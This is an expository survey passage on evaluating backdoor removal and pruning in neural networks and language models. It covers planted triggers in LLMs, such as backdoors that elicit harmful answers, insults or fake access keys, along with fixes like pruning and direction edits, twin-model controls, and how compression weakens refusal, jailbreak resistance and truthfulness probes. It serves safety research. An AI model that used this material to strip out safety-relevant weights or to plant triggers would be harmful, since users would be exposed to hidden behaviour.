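Unlearning is hard to judge partly because nobody has a full list of the information a model contains about a subject. Backdoor removal is easier to check. A backdoor is a planted response to a trigger, such as an unusual word, and an experimenter who trains one into a model knows both the trigger and the response. The experimenter can then use prompts with the trigger to test whether a fix has removed the backdoor, and prompts without it to see what else the fix has changed.

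### Pruning idle neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. A backdoored network still handles normal inputs well, so they reasoned that the backdoor must use spare capacity. In support of this, they found that some neurons were idle on clean inputs but active on inputs containing the trigger.

They pruned neurons in one late layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs. Removing the first neurons had no effect. The next ones supported only the backdoor, and the ones after that were needed for normal inputs. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when the backdoor has gone, so the researchers used accuracy as the stopping rule and pruned until it had fallen by about 4%. The backdoor's success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted response, fell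 from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for digits and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

Pruning can do far more damage when the backdoor uses the same neurons as the network's normal work instead of idle ones. Liu and colleagues also built networks of this kind. For digit recognition, getting the backdoor's success rate down to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% when the backdoor used idle neurons. For face recognition, accuracy was already below 23% by the time the backdoor began to fail.

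Fine-pruning prunes a network and then briefly fine-tunes it on clean data. It cut the success rate of the original digit backdoor to 2% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. For traffic signs, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. Training after pruning can repair damage, but it also makes the damage harder to measure, because the final score combines the harm from pruning with the benefit of extra training.

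### Pruning backdoored language models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested in *ToxScreen* whether backdoors in language models are also confined to a few components. They planted backdoors in models of about 1 to 70 billion weights and pruned the models in several ways. One kind of backdoor made a model answer harmful requests, and another made its answers strongly negative in tone.

| Backdoor | What the researchers removed | Success rate | MMLU score |
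| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers | Nothing | 21% | 0.58 |
| | Half the attention heads | 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| | Half the feed-forward blocks | 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| | Half of all weights | 2% | 0.30 |
| Negative tone | Nothing | 46% | 0.58 |
| | Half the heads or feed-forward blocks | 26% | 0.44 |
| | 90% | 61–81% | 0.24 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the harmful-answer backdoor is more localised than general ability, because removing half the heads or feed-forward blocks at least halved the backdoor's success rate while the models kept about 75% of their MMLU score. After correction for guessing, the models kept only 55% to 61%. The backdoor's success rate still fell faster than general knowledge, but not by much, and few developers would accept such a loss of knowledge. Part of the fall in the success rate may also be due to the models' lost ability.

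The negative-tone backdoor was at least as spread out as general ability. After the heaviest pruning, its success rate rose even though the models were guessing on MMLU. The researchers suggest that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. The language model grading the answers may instead have counted garbled text as negative. Pruning models without a backdoor and grading them the same way would help distinguish these explanations. Hughes and colleagues had trained such control models but describe pruning only the backdoored ones.

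Even a planted backdoor can respond to triggers the experimenter did not intend. Hughes and colleagues planted one for phrases about Joe Biden, but it also responded to the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried only the intended trigger could approve a fix that left the others working.

More careful selection of heads may not help much. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six strategies on BERT, an older model, used here to classify film reviews. For one backdoor, the best strategy reduced the share of negative reviews that BERT labelled positive from 41.7% to 31.7%, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed near 92%. But fine-tuning with larger training steps and no pruning reduced the share to 33.4%. For a second backdoor, the share was 28.1% with the best pruning strategy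 and 28.2% with fine-tuning. The paper gives no figure for an unpoisoned model, which would also misread some of these reviews, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor direction without removing refusal

A developer can also remove a direction instead of whole components. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a fake access key into code. To find a backdoor's direction, they averaged the stream vectors for responses with the trigger and for responses without it, and used the difference between the two averages, with a small adjustment. They then edited the weights of the middle and late layers so that those layers could no longer write along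 that direction.

The simplest version of this edit weakened refusal, so the NEEDLE method also protects a refusal subspace, made up of four directions linked to refusal. The table shows results for one insult backdoor in Gemma. Capability is the average score on five general tests, and the last column shows the change in the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

| What the edit protects | Backdoor success rate | Capability lost | Change in harmful answers |
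| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.5% | 0.3% | +14.0 points |
| One refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.7% | +11.6 points |
| Four refusal directions (NEEDLE) | 3.0% | 0.2% | +5.8 points |
| Four directions, editing every layer | 0% | 4.1% | +2.1 points |

Protecting one refusal direction prevented only a small part of the damage, because most of the overlap was with other refusal directions. In Gemma, the cosine between the insult direction and the main refusal direction averaged 0.11, but its cosine with the four-direction subspace was 0.40. In Qwen, the figures were 0.29 and 0.59. The capability tests did not detect this problem, since the first three versions of the edit all lost less than 1% on them.

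The extra directions also affect behaviour. Gemma refused 95% of a set of harmful requests. Refusals fell to 48% when the researchers removed the main refusal direction at one middle layer, and to 27% when they removed only the other three directions. Equally large changes in random directions also lowered refusals, to between 73% and 92% in the first case and between 64% and 74% in the second. Refusal is therefore somewhat sensitive to any change of this size, but much more sensitive to the removal of these directions.

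The protection works by changing which way the edit pushes. Let $b$ be the backdoor direction, $R$ a matrix whose columns are the four refusal directions, and $W$ a weight matrix that writes to the stream. NEEDLE takes the part of $b$ outside the refusal subspace and uses it to cancel whatever $W$ writes along $b$:

$$u = b - RR^\top b, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

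Since $b^\top u = \lVert u\rVert^2$, the new matrix writes nothing along $b$. Since $R^\top u = 0$, it writes the same amount as before along each refusal direction. But the edit must be $1/\lVert u\rVert$ times as large as an unprotected one. If the overlap is 0.6, then $\lVert u\rVert$ is 0.8 and the edit is 25% larger. If the backdoor direction lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, $u$ would be zero and no such edit would exist. This fits the finding that NEEDLE was least effective against backdoors that trigger refusals, which still worked up to 15.5% of the time in Qwen.

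Edits to early layers also change the inputs to later layers, so refusal can drift even if every matrix satisfies the formula. NEEDLE therefore edits one layer at a time and adds a correction for the drift so far.

The next table gives averages over all six backdoors in Gemma, with gains shown as negative losses. CROW is a fine-tuning method that encourages neighbouring layers to have similar activations.

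| Method | Backdoor success rate | Capability lost | Change in harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.5% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% | +4.0 points |
| CROW | 5.0% | 14.8% | +19.8 points |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.3% | −0.8% | +1.4 points |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples plus the trigger | 29.4% | −0.7% | +6.0 points |

In Qwen, NEEDLE lowered the backdoors' average success rate from 99.1% to 5.0% and capability by 0.7%. The rate of harmful answers fell by 3.7 points on average, but only because it fell by 28.5 points for one backdoor. It rose by an average of 1.2 points across the other five.

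In Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, NEEDLE removed an insult backdoor without changing the rate of harmful answers. The model's size may not explain the unchanged rate, because its backdoor training had also included examples of refusing harmful requests. Kim and colleagues did not test whether further training would bring the backdoors back. NEEDLE also works only when the trigger is known.

### The cost to a model with nothing to remove

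Fine-tuning made Gemma slightly better at general tests even where it failed to remove the backdoor, so the gain can't come entirely from the removal. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), training that plants a backdoor can also improve a model, so methods such as CROW may lower its scores by undoing that improvement. In both cases, comparing a backdoored model before and after a fix doesn't isolate the effect of removing the backdoor.

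Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, propose a control for this. They train a twin of the backdoored model with the same data, settings and random seed, but without the poisoned examples. They then apply the same removal method to both. If $Q$ is accuracy on clean inputs and $D$ is the removal method, the two costs are

$$\text{reported cost} = Q(\text{poisoned}) - Q(D(\text{poisoned})), \qquad \text{tare} = Q(\text{twin}) - Q(D(\text{twin}))$$

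The tare is the damage the procedure does to a model that has no backdoor. The benchmark software would not run without poisoned images, so most twins had up to ten among 50,000 images. The researchers rejected any twin in which the backdoor worked at least 5% of the time. The table shows average results, in percentage points, for one backdoor in small image classifiers.

| Method | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
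| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| ANP, which prunes neurons | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU, an unlearning method | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU, an unlearning method | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

Fine-pruning slightly improves the model on the usual measure but lowers the twin's score by about one point. The poisoned models started 2.06 points below their twins, so they had more to regain in the training that follows pruning.

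The last column subtracts the effect of the procedure, as measured on a twin, but Xu and colleagues show that this doesn't isolate the effect of losing the backdoor. They made clean models worse, either by mislabelling some training images or by using fewer of them, until both kinds started about 1.2 points below their twins. None of these models had a backdoor, so the difference should have been zero if it measured only the effect of losing one. It was −0.65 for the models trained on mislabelled images and +0.25 for those trained on fewer images, though the second figure is within the margin of error.

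The starting point can even determine whether removal appears to raise or lower accuracy. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, but for three of the benchmark's 16 backdoors, a configuration error kept the steps large throughout and left the models undertrained. For one of these backdoors, three removal methods raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After Xu and colleagues corrected the setting, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points, so the earlier gain had come from finishing the training. Of the 48 papers on backdoor removal that they read, two had relied on these undertrained models to claim that removal had no side effects.

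The drop in performance also depends on how much clean data the developer has for repairs. Fine-pruning lowered the score of a model without a backdoor by 3.79 points when the developer had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. A published drop is hard to interpret unless the researchers say how much repair data they used.

These results all come from image classifiers. In an exploratory test on the language model Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, removal lowered the MMLU score by 11.5 points, and the twins' scores fell by about 10. The settings were too harsh for practical use, and Xu and colleagues base no claim on the test.

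### A twin for an ordinary fault

To make a twin, an experimenter has to know which training examples caused the fault, and nobody knows this for sycophancy or false statements. The ideal twin would be the same model with only the fault missing, which is what the fix is supposed to produce.

A developer who suspects one stage of training could repeat that stage without the suspect data. This is feasible for a short round of fine-tuning but very expensive if the fault arose earlier. Leaving out the data also changes more than the fault. For example, excluding every conversation in which an assistant agrees with a user would remove many in which the user was right.

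Using an earlier version of the model, saved before the fault appeared, takes less compute. But that version has had less training, so any fine-tuning in the fix may improve it more than it would improve the finished model, as happened with the undertrained image classifiers.

Another substitute for the twin is an independently trained model. When Xu and colleagues used a clean model trained in the same way from a different random start, the average error was 0.12 to 0.68 points for the four most stable removal methods and 1.58 to 6.79 for the other four. However, training another model in the same way would probably reproduce an ordinary fault. The substitute would have to be trained differently, which Xu and colleagues warn can bias the comparison.

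Even with a good twin, a fix that searches for its target may not do the same thing to both models. One method in the image tests repairs a model only if it detects a backdoor, and it acted on only five of 11 twins. Similarly, a search for heads that cause sycophancy might choose different heads in a model that isn't sycophantic. A developer could instead remove the same number of heads from the twin, but that would be closer to a size-matched random control.

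The most practical option may be to plant an artificial fault in one copy of the model, train a second copy without it, and apply the fix to both. This would measure how the fix affects a similar model without the planted fault, but it would not show how closely the real fault is tied to useful abilities. That differed even between the two backdoors that Hughes and colleagues pruned.

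## Evidence from models whose weights are pruned to save computation

Engineers usually prune a language model to make it faster or smaller. They set some of its weights to zero and hope it will otherwise behave as before. Because this pruning is not meant to change behaviour, any change in refusal, truthfulness or confidence is a side effect.

The usual methods keep the weights that matter most on ordinary text. Wanda, a common one, scores the weight that connects input *j* of a layer to output *i* as

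$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

where $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures how strong input *j* is over a sample of text, typically web pages. For each output, Wanda zeroes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT, another common method, tries to keep each layer's output close to the original. Engineers often use these methods to remove half of a model's weights.

Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time, because graphics chips process zeros like any other number. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B processed about 41,500 tokens a second before pruning and 42,300 after Wanda removed half the weights. Removing exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern the chips can exploit, raised the speed to 71,200. But this pattern leaves less choice about which weights to remove, so it does more damage. The model's score on GSM8K,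 the school mathematics test, fell from 76.8 to 19.5 with scattered zeros and to 4.4 with the two-in-four pattern.

Half of a model's weights is at least 50,000 times the share that B-TAP removes, so we shouldn't expect a targeted fix to do this much damage. Wanda also selects weights differently. It removes those that do little on ordinary text, while a targeted fix removes those that some behaviour depends on, so the fix can do concentrated damage by removing far fewer. The evidence from compressed models is most useful for showing which changes the standard tests miss.

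### Refusal and jailbreaks

In 2024, two groups published results on refusal that seem to conflict. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used the pruning method Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention weights from three models with 7 billion weights. They put each of 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak prompts and counted refusals. Llama 2's refusal rate rose by 8.5% on average after moderate pruning, but with 30% of its attention weights removed, the model was easier to jailbreak than before pruning. Mistral, which was the least resistant model before pruning, hardly changed.

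Hasan and colleagues counted wrong and irrelevant answers as successful jailbreaks, so the improvement in jailbreak resistance cannot come from damaged models writing nonsense. Scores on general tests barely changed when resistance later declined. Llama 2 was more resistant than the original with 20% of its weights removed and less resistant with 30% removed, but its MMLU score fell only from 47.5 to 47.0 between those two levels. It scored 48.3 before pruning.

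*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that about 3% of a model's weights were needed for safety but not for general usefulness. Removing them compromised safety without much effect on usefulness.

The two results are compatible because the researchers removed different weights. A method that removes the weights that matter least on ordinary text can take out a fifth of the attention weights and miss most of the ones behind refusal, while a targeted search can find them and remove far fewer weights. The drop at 30% may mean that Wanda had begun to remove them too, though neither study tested this. Targeted pruning can also increase refusal. Si and colleagues used it to raise refusal from 55.7% to 93.2% on one set of harmful requests. Removing whole layers, however, lowered refusal in all four small models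 that Dhoka and colleagues tested.

The effect of pruning also depends on the model's training. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights behind harmful answers and then applied a jailbreak, refusals rose in models with alignment training and fell in models without it. This fits the finding that pruning helped Llama 2, which had the most safety training of the three models, and did little for Mistral.

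The text used to score the weights also affects how well a pruned model resists jailbreaks. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that one kind of jailbreak succeeded against Llama 2 in 9% of attempts before pruning, 13% after Wanda pruned it using scores from alignment data, and 24% when the scores came from general instructions. Removing the smallest weights, without regard to their inputs, raised the rate to 35%. In most models, pruning also changed where in the network the refusal direction originates, while quantisation did not. A developer who wants to edit that direction in a pruned model would therefore have to find it again.

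### Refusal after removing half the weights

The newer evidence covers heavier pruning. The table shows some results from *UNICOMP*. Refusal is the percentage of malicious requests that the model declined. The safety score combines refusal with two other tests, and a score of 100 means no change from the unpruned model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, refusal | Llama, safety score | Qwen2.5 7B, refusal | Qwen, safety score |
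| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 87.0 | – | 91.0 | – |
| Wanda, half removed | 77.9 | 100.7 | 85.9 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 80.1 | 100.9 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Wanda, two in four | 59.5 | 95.7 | 83.8 | 89.3 |
| SparseGPT, two in four | 68.3 | 99.1 | 79.4 | 92.3 |

All eight pruned models refused fewer malicious requests, but two of the Llama models have safety scores above 100. The score averages three ratios. For Llama after Wanda removed half the weights, these are 0.90 for refusing malicious requests, 1.05 for resisting jailbreaks and 1.08 for handling harmless prompts that look unsafe. The gains on the last two slightly outweigh the nine-point drop in refusals. The version whose refusal rate fell 27 points still scores 95.7.

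The jailbreak figures deserve little weight. The grading program's verdicts matched a human's on only 61.5% of a small sample of jailbreak answers, but on all of the sampled answers to malicious requests. Also, 13 of the 19 jailbreak figures match, to two decimal places, a figure for refusing malicious requests elsewhere in the same table, which is hard to explain by chance and may be a copying error. Qwen's lowest safety scores depend on these figures, since its jailbreak resistance fell from 86.97 to exactly 35.00 under both methods.

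This also weakens the study's main claim about safety. Across 17 compressed models, some of them quantised or distilled (retrained from a larger model) rather than pruned, von Rad and colleagues found a correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and the safety score. They conclude that performance does not predict safety. The refusal figures support a simpler version of this point. Qwen kept 93% of its general knowledge score after SparseGPT removed half its weights, but its refusal rate for malicious requests fell by nine points.

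*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) tested the same Qwen model. Jailbreaks succeeded in 7.7% of cases before pruning, 9.0% after SparseGPT removed a fifth of the weights, 17.3% after it removed half, and 25.0% with the two-in-four pattern. Resistance fell steadily, even at the moderate level. Removing half the weights by size alone lowered the success rate to 5.7%, but that model scored zero on both mathematics and coding, so it was probably too damaged to give harmful help. The paper also shows that pruning can expose behaviour absent from the full model, so developers have to test the edited model itself.

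Engineers can try to protect refusal while they prune. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, modified a method that chooses which groups of weights to skip while the model runs. They first recorded how active each group was on harmful and on harmless prompts. When new prompts produce activity closer to the harmful pattern, their version keeps the groups that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of the total, and chooses the rest in the usual way.

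With 30% of the groups skipped, Llama 2 refused 57% of the prompts with this protection, 38% with the usual selection and 32% with random selection. Choosing weights for general usefulness therefore preserved refusal only slightly better than choosing them at random. The study doesn't measure how much refusal was lost overall, because it defines the unpruned model's behaviour as perfect. Some of its figures are also inconsistent, such as the usual method's accuracy at telling harmful from harmless prompts, which is 0.624 in a table but 0.575 in the text. The protected version has an advantage in all three models tested, but the exact size of that advantage is uncertain.

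Studies disagree about how pruning affects refusal mostly because they remove different weights, remove different amounts, and start from models with different safety training. Removing a small share of weights that have little effect on the model can leave refusal unchanged or raise it slightly, but refusal falls when pruning removes a larger share or happens to remove weights that refusal depends on.

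### Truthfulness

Pruning can make a model's false statements harder to detect. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements, such as sentences placing a city in a country. They trained probes to classify each statement as true or false using the stream vector at its end, taken from a layer about a third of the way through the network. They tested the probes on a topic left out of training. The table shows average accuracy for three kinds of probe.

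| Probe | Unpruned model | After Wanda removed half the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, a standard classifier | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| CCS, which trains without true/false labels | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| TTPD, which allows for negated sentences | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The researchers trained new probes for the pruned model, and these were still less accurate, which shows that the difference between true and false statements had become harder for probes to detect. Accuracy fell more on negated statements. The logistic-regression probe's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.90 on sentences about cities, and from 0.99 to 0.72 on the same sentences with "not" added.

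These figures measure how well a classifier, or probe, can recognise falsehoods, not how often the model states them. They matter to a developer who uses a probe to flag doubtful answers or trigger an edit, because removing parts of the model could weaken the probe while hardly changing the model's answers. The developer would have to retest the probe after the removal.

Fu and colleagues also tried to protect this information by removing fewer weights from the middle layers, where it is clearest. With the TTPD probe, their method scored 0.879, compared with 0.856 for ordinary Wanda. But an existing method that prunes unevenly for other reasons scored 0.878, so nearly all of the improvement came from uneven pruning in general.

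The best evidence on the truthfulness of answers again comes from *UNICOMP*. After Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, its average score on questions it had to answer from its own knowledge fell from 51.8 to 34.3. Its score for judging claims against evidence in the prompt barely changed, from 66.8 to 66.6. In Qwen, the first score fell from 58.0 to 49.0 and the second rose from 63.7 to 66.1. Merullo and colleagues similarly found that removing memorised text damaged factual recall but not answers based on a supplied passage. A fix for false statements therefore needs testing both with and without a source in the prompt.

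The overall truthfulness scores of the 17 compressed models correlated strongly with how much general performance they had kept. A sharp drop on ordinary benchmarks therefore suggests that a model has also become less truthful, but it is weak evidence about refusal.

### Changed answers behind a stable score

A pruned model can keep its accuracy and still give different answers. A flip is a test item that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Take an invented test of 1,000 questions, on which both the original and the pruned model get 70% right:

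| | Pruned model right | Pruned model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | 650 | 50 | 700 |
| Original wrong | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Accuracy hasn't moved, but 100 answers have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $b$ answers are newly wrong and $c$ are newly right out of $n$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

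The first measure subtracts the two kinds of flip and the second adds them, so equal numbers disappear from the first.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed that this happens in practice. They mainly studied quantised models. Accuracy usually stayed within 2% of the original, while the flip rate was often above 5% and reached 13.6%. They saw the same pattern in a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. As they pruned more of its weights with Wanda, accuracy on MMLU barely changed but flips increased steadily. Removing the last layers one by one had a similar effect.

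According to Dutta and colleagues, damage corrects so many answers because the probabilities of a model's first and second choices tend to be closer when its answer is wrong. In the largest Llama 2 model, the gap between them averaged 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for right ones. A small disturbance is more likely to change an answer with a small gap, so it changes a larger share of the wrong answers. In one quantised version, 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones changed.

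Suppose these rates apply to 1,000 four-choice questions and a third of the changed wrong answers become right. If the original model got 500 right, it loses 25 right answers and gains 22, so accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. If it got 700 right, it loses 35 and gains 13, so accuracy falls by 2.2 points. According to the researchers, the share that becomes right is usually above a third, which would bring the gains and losses closer together. Flips should therefore be hardest to detect from accuracy on tests where the original model scores low.

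Not all flips are harmful, and some occur where the model was nearly tied between two answers. But people and GPT-4 both judged the compressed models with many flips to be significantly worse in open-ended conversation. The 50 newly wrong answers are also a problem for anyone who has already checked the original model's answers on a particular task, because that person has no reason to look for new errors.

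### From shifted probabilities to changed tokens

Counting right and wrong answers requires a test with an answer key. On other text, a tester can compare the two models' probabilities for each next token. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied how well such comparisons predict a change in the most likely token, which Felicio also calls a flip. This definition is looser than a flip between right and wrong, since an answer can change its wording and stay correct.

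The best predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities, averaged over the text:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|p_t(v)-q_t(v)\right|$$

Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the original and the altered model's probabilities for token *v* at position *t*, and *T* is the number of positions. If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 and the altered model gives them 0.42, 0.48 and 0.10, total variation at that position is 0.08 and the most likely token changes from the first to the second.

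Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with the originals. The alterations included quantisation, three kinds of weight pruning and layer removal. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and this ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. An average total variation of 0.08 therefore means about 8% of top tokens have changed.

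Most reports on compressed models give a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}, \qquad \text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The square root appears because a small disturbance changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to its size, but raises the KL divergence in proportion to its size squared. KL divergence is hard to convert into a share of changed tokens because the factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. A KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens had changed. κ varies mainly because a few tokens account for most of the divergence on some texts. When Felicio compared results across models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs. The copy with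 the lower total variation had more changed tokens in 1.3% of pairs.

The near-equality of total variation and flips is an observed regularity, and the guarantee is much weaker. Suppose the original model's top token leads the second by δ in probability. For another token to overtake it, the probability the leader loses and the probability the other token gains must together cover δ. Neither can exceed the total variation at that position, so the total variation must be at least δ/2. It follows that, for any positive $h$,

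$$\text{flip rate} \le F(h) + \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h}$$

where $F(h)$ is the share of positions at which the lead is smaller than $h$. If 5% of positions have a lead below 0.2 and total variation is 0.01, the bound allows 15% of top tokens to change, although the usual ratio predicts about 1%.

The usual ratio may not hold when parts of a model are removed to make it safer. Felicio attributes the ratio to compression disturbing a model's logits much as random noise would, and warns that the ratio needs checking for other changes, such as fine-tuning. A removal aimed at one behaviour is meant to have a less random effect. The ratio also fell to 0.91 on computer code in one of the three models tested later.

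A larger problem is that these measures don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Felicio pruned Gemma 3 4B in two ways that gave the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens on GSM8K, but one version lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. The models being compared also received the same preceding text at every position, so the measures don't capture how an early change affects the rest of a long answer. An average over ordinary text can also miss a change confined to a few topics, such as Llama refusing harmless financial questions because of B-TAP. Total variation takes little compute to measure, but a low value does not show that the removal was harmless.

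### What recalibration cannot restore

Pruning can also make a model's confidence match its accuracy less well, as removing attention layers did in experiments by Tropeano and colleagues. Developers can often correct general overconfidence or underconfidence afterwards, commonly with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out examples. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy but never changes which answer the model ranks first.

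A low ECE after such a correction can be misleading. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers a person should check, because right and wrong answers get the same value.

Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, measured a related loss in classification tasks. They used conformal prediction, in which a model returns a set of possible labels instead of one. The method scores each label by the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely labels score high. It then sets a threshold high enough to include the desired share of correct labels on held-out examples. With 1,024 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 923rd smallest of the correct labels' scores. For a new input, the model returns every label that scores no higher than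 the threshold.

The set will contain the right label at least 90% of the time on average, as long as new inputs are like the held-out examples and the developer finished changing the model before using those examples. This holds for any model, however damaged, because a worse model gets a looser threshold and returns more labels. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on a task with 14 labels. CPP is the researchers' own pruning method, used here with SparseGPT.

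| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | Sets with the right label | Labels per set | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned | 0.78 | 90.2% | 4.5 | 6.12 |
| SparseGPT, half removed | 0.61 | 90.1% | 8.9 | 7.25 |
| SparseGPT with CPP, half removed | 0.65 | 90.2% | 7.2 | 7.28 |

Recalibration restored the 90% coverage, but the pruned model's label sets had to include almost nine of the 14 labels to reach it, about twice as many as before. Each answer would be much less useful to a person sorting documents. Shrinking the sets again without losing coverage would require a model that better separates right labels from wrong ones, which adjusting the threshold or temperature can't achieve.

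CPP tries to keep this separation by adding a term to the pruning score. For a weight $w$ and a label score $s$, the term is

$$w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial w}\right)^2\right]$$

which is the average square of the first-order estimate of how much removing the weight would change the score. It reduced the sets from 8.9 labels to 7.2, while perplexity was slightly worse than with SparseGPT alone. A developer who compared the two pruned models by perplexity would have missed the improvement.

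Much of the benefit seems to come from using gradients of any kind. In tests on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Wanda alone gave sets of 11.2 labels and an accuracy of 0.310. Adding an ordinary gradient score gave 9.2 labels and 0.352, while adding the basic version of CPP gave 9.0 labels and 0.297. The difference in set size between these two additions was within the margin of error. A version of CPP that concentrates on labels near the threshold, and needs more computation, reached 8.4 labels with an accuracy of 0.319.

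Shihab and colleagues tested only classification with fixed labels, so the set sizes don't carry over to free text. The 90% guarantee is an average, so a model can meet it while failing on a rare or vulnerable group. The guarantee applies only to the exact version the developer recalibrated, so a developer who later removes different weights or rewrites the prompt has to set the threshold again on fresh examples.

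## Broad searches for unexpected changes in behaviour

Flips and total variation don't show what kind of change a removal has made, and benchmarks cover only behaviours that somebody chose to test. Researchers have looked more widely by having one language model describe how two others differ, by testing edited models on a task unrelated to the edit, and by measuring dozens of behaviours at once.

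### Letting a model describe the differences

Pope and colleagues automated what a careful tester might do by hand: read answers from both models, guess at a difference, and check the guess on new answers. Their program starts with a bank of prompts sorted into clusters of related ones. The original and the edited model answer the same prompts with the same settings, so differences between their answers can't come from the prompts. One bank, Persona, has 135 ready-made clusters of statements, each about a trait or belief such as agreeableness. The program sorts TruthfulQA's questions into 15 clusters, and the sentence openings in BOLD, a social bias test based on Wikipedia articles, into 50.

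For each cluster, a strong language model reads about 20 answers from each of the two models and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ. A second language model, the judge, tests the hypothesis on answers to other prompts in the cluster. It sees one answer at a time, with no label showing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. The program summarises these scores as an AUC, the probability that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the edited model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

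If 200 useless hypotheses each had a 5% chance of passing, about ten would pass by luck. The program therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the share of false findings. It computes a p-value for each of the $M$ hypotheses from a prompt bank, which is the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were useless. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

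$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M} \times 0.05$$

The procedure ranks the hypotheses by p-value, smallest first, and finds the highest rank at which the p-value is at most 0.05 times the rank divided by the number of hypotheses. Every hypothesis up to that rank passes. With 50 hypotheses, for example, the tenth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.01 for exactly ten to pass. On average, no more than about 5% of the hypotheses that pass should be false. A language model then summarises the themes that recur in them.

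To check the program, the researchers told one copy of a Gemini model to answer as a person with a particular trait, such as an interest in music, and compared it with an unaltered copy. They did this four times for each of 36 traits, ignoring the cluster about the trait being tested. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the trait, and on average 65% of the other 35 clusters produced a hypothesis that identified it. The lowest figure was 10%, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, probably because the model was reluctant to play that role.

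The average AUC was 0.94, but this was an easy test because a persona affects almost every answer. Removing part of a model is likely to have subtler side effects.

### Findings for edited models

One of the edited models was a version of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. None of the 135 Persona hypotheses passed, and on average fewer than one of the 15 TruthfulQA hypotheses did, but about ten of the 50 BOLD hypotheses passed. This model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing words, or gave vague answers. It also made more factual errors, such as giving people the wrong roles. None of the BOLD hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

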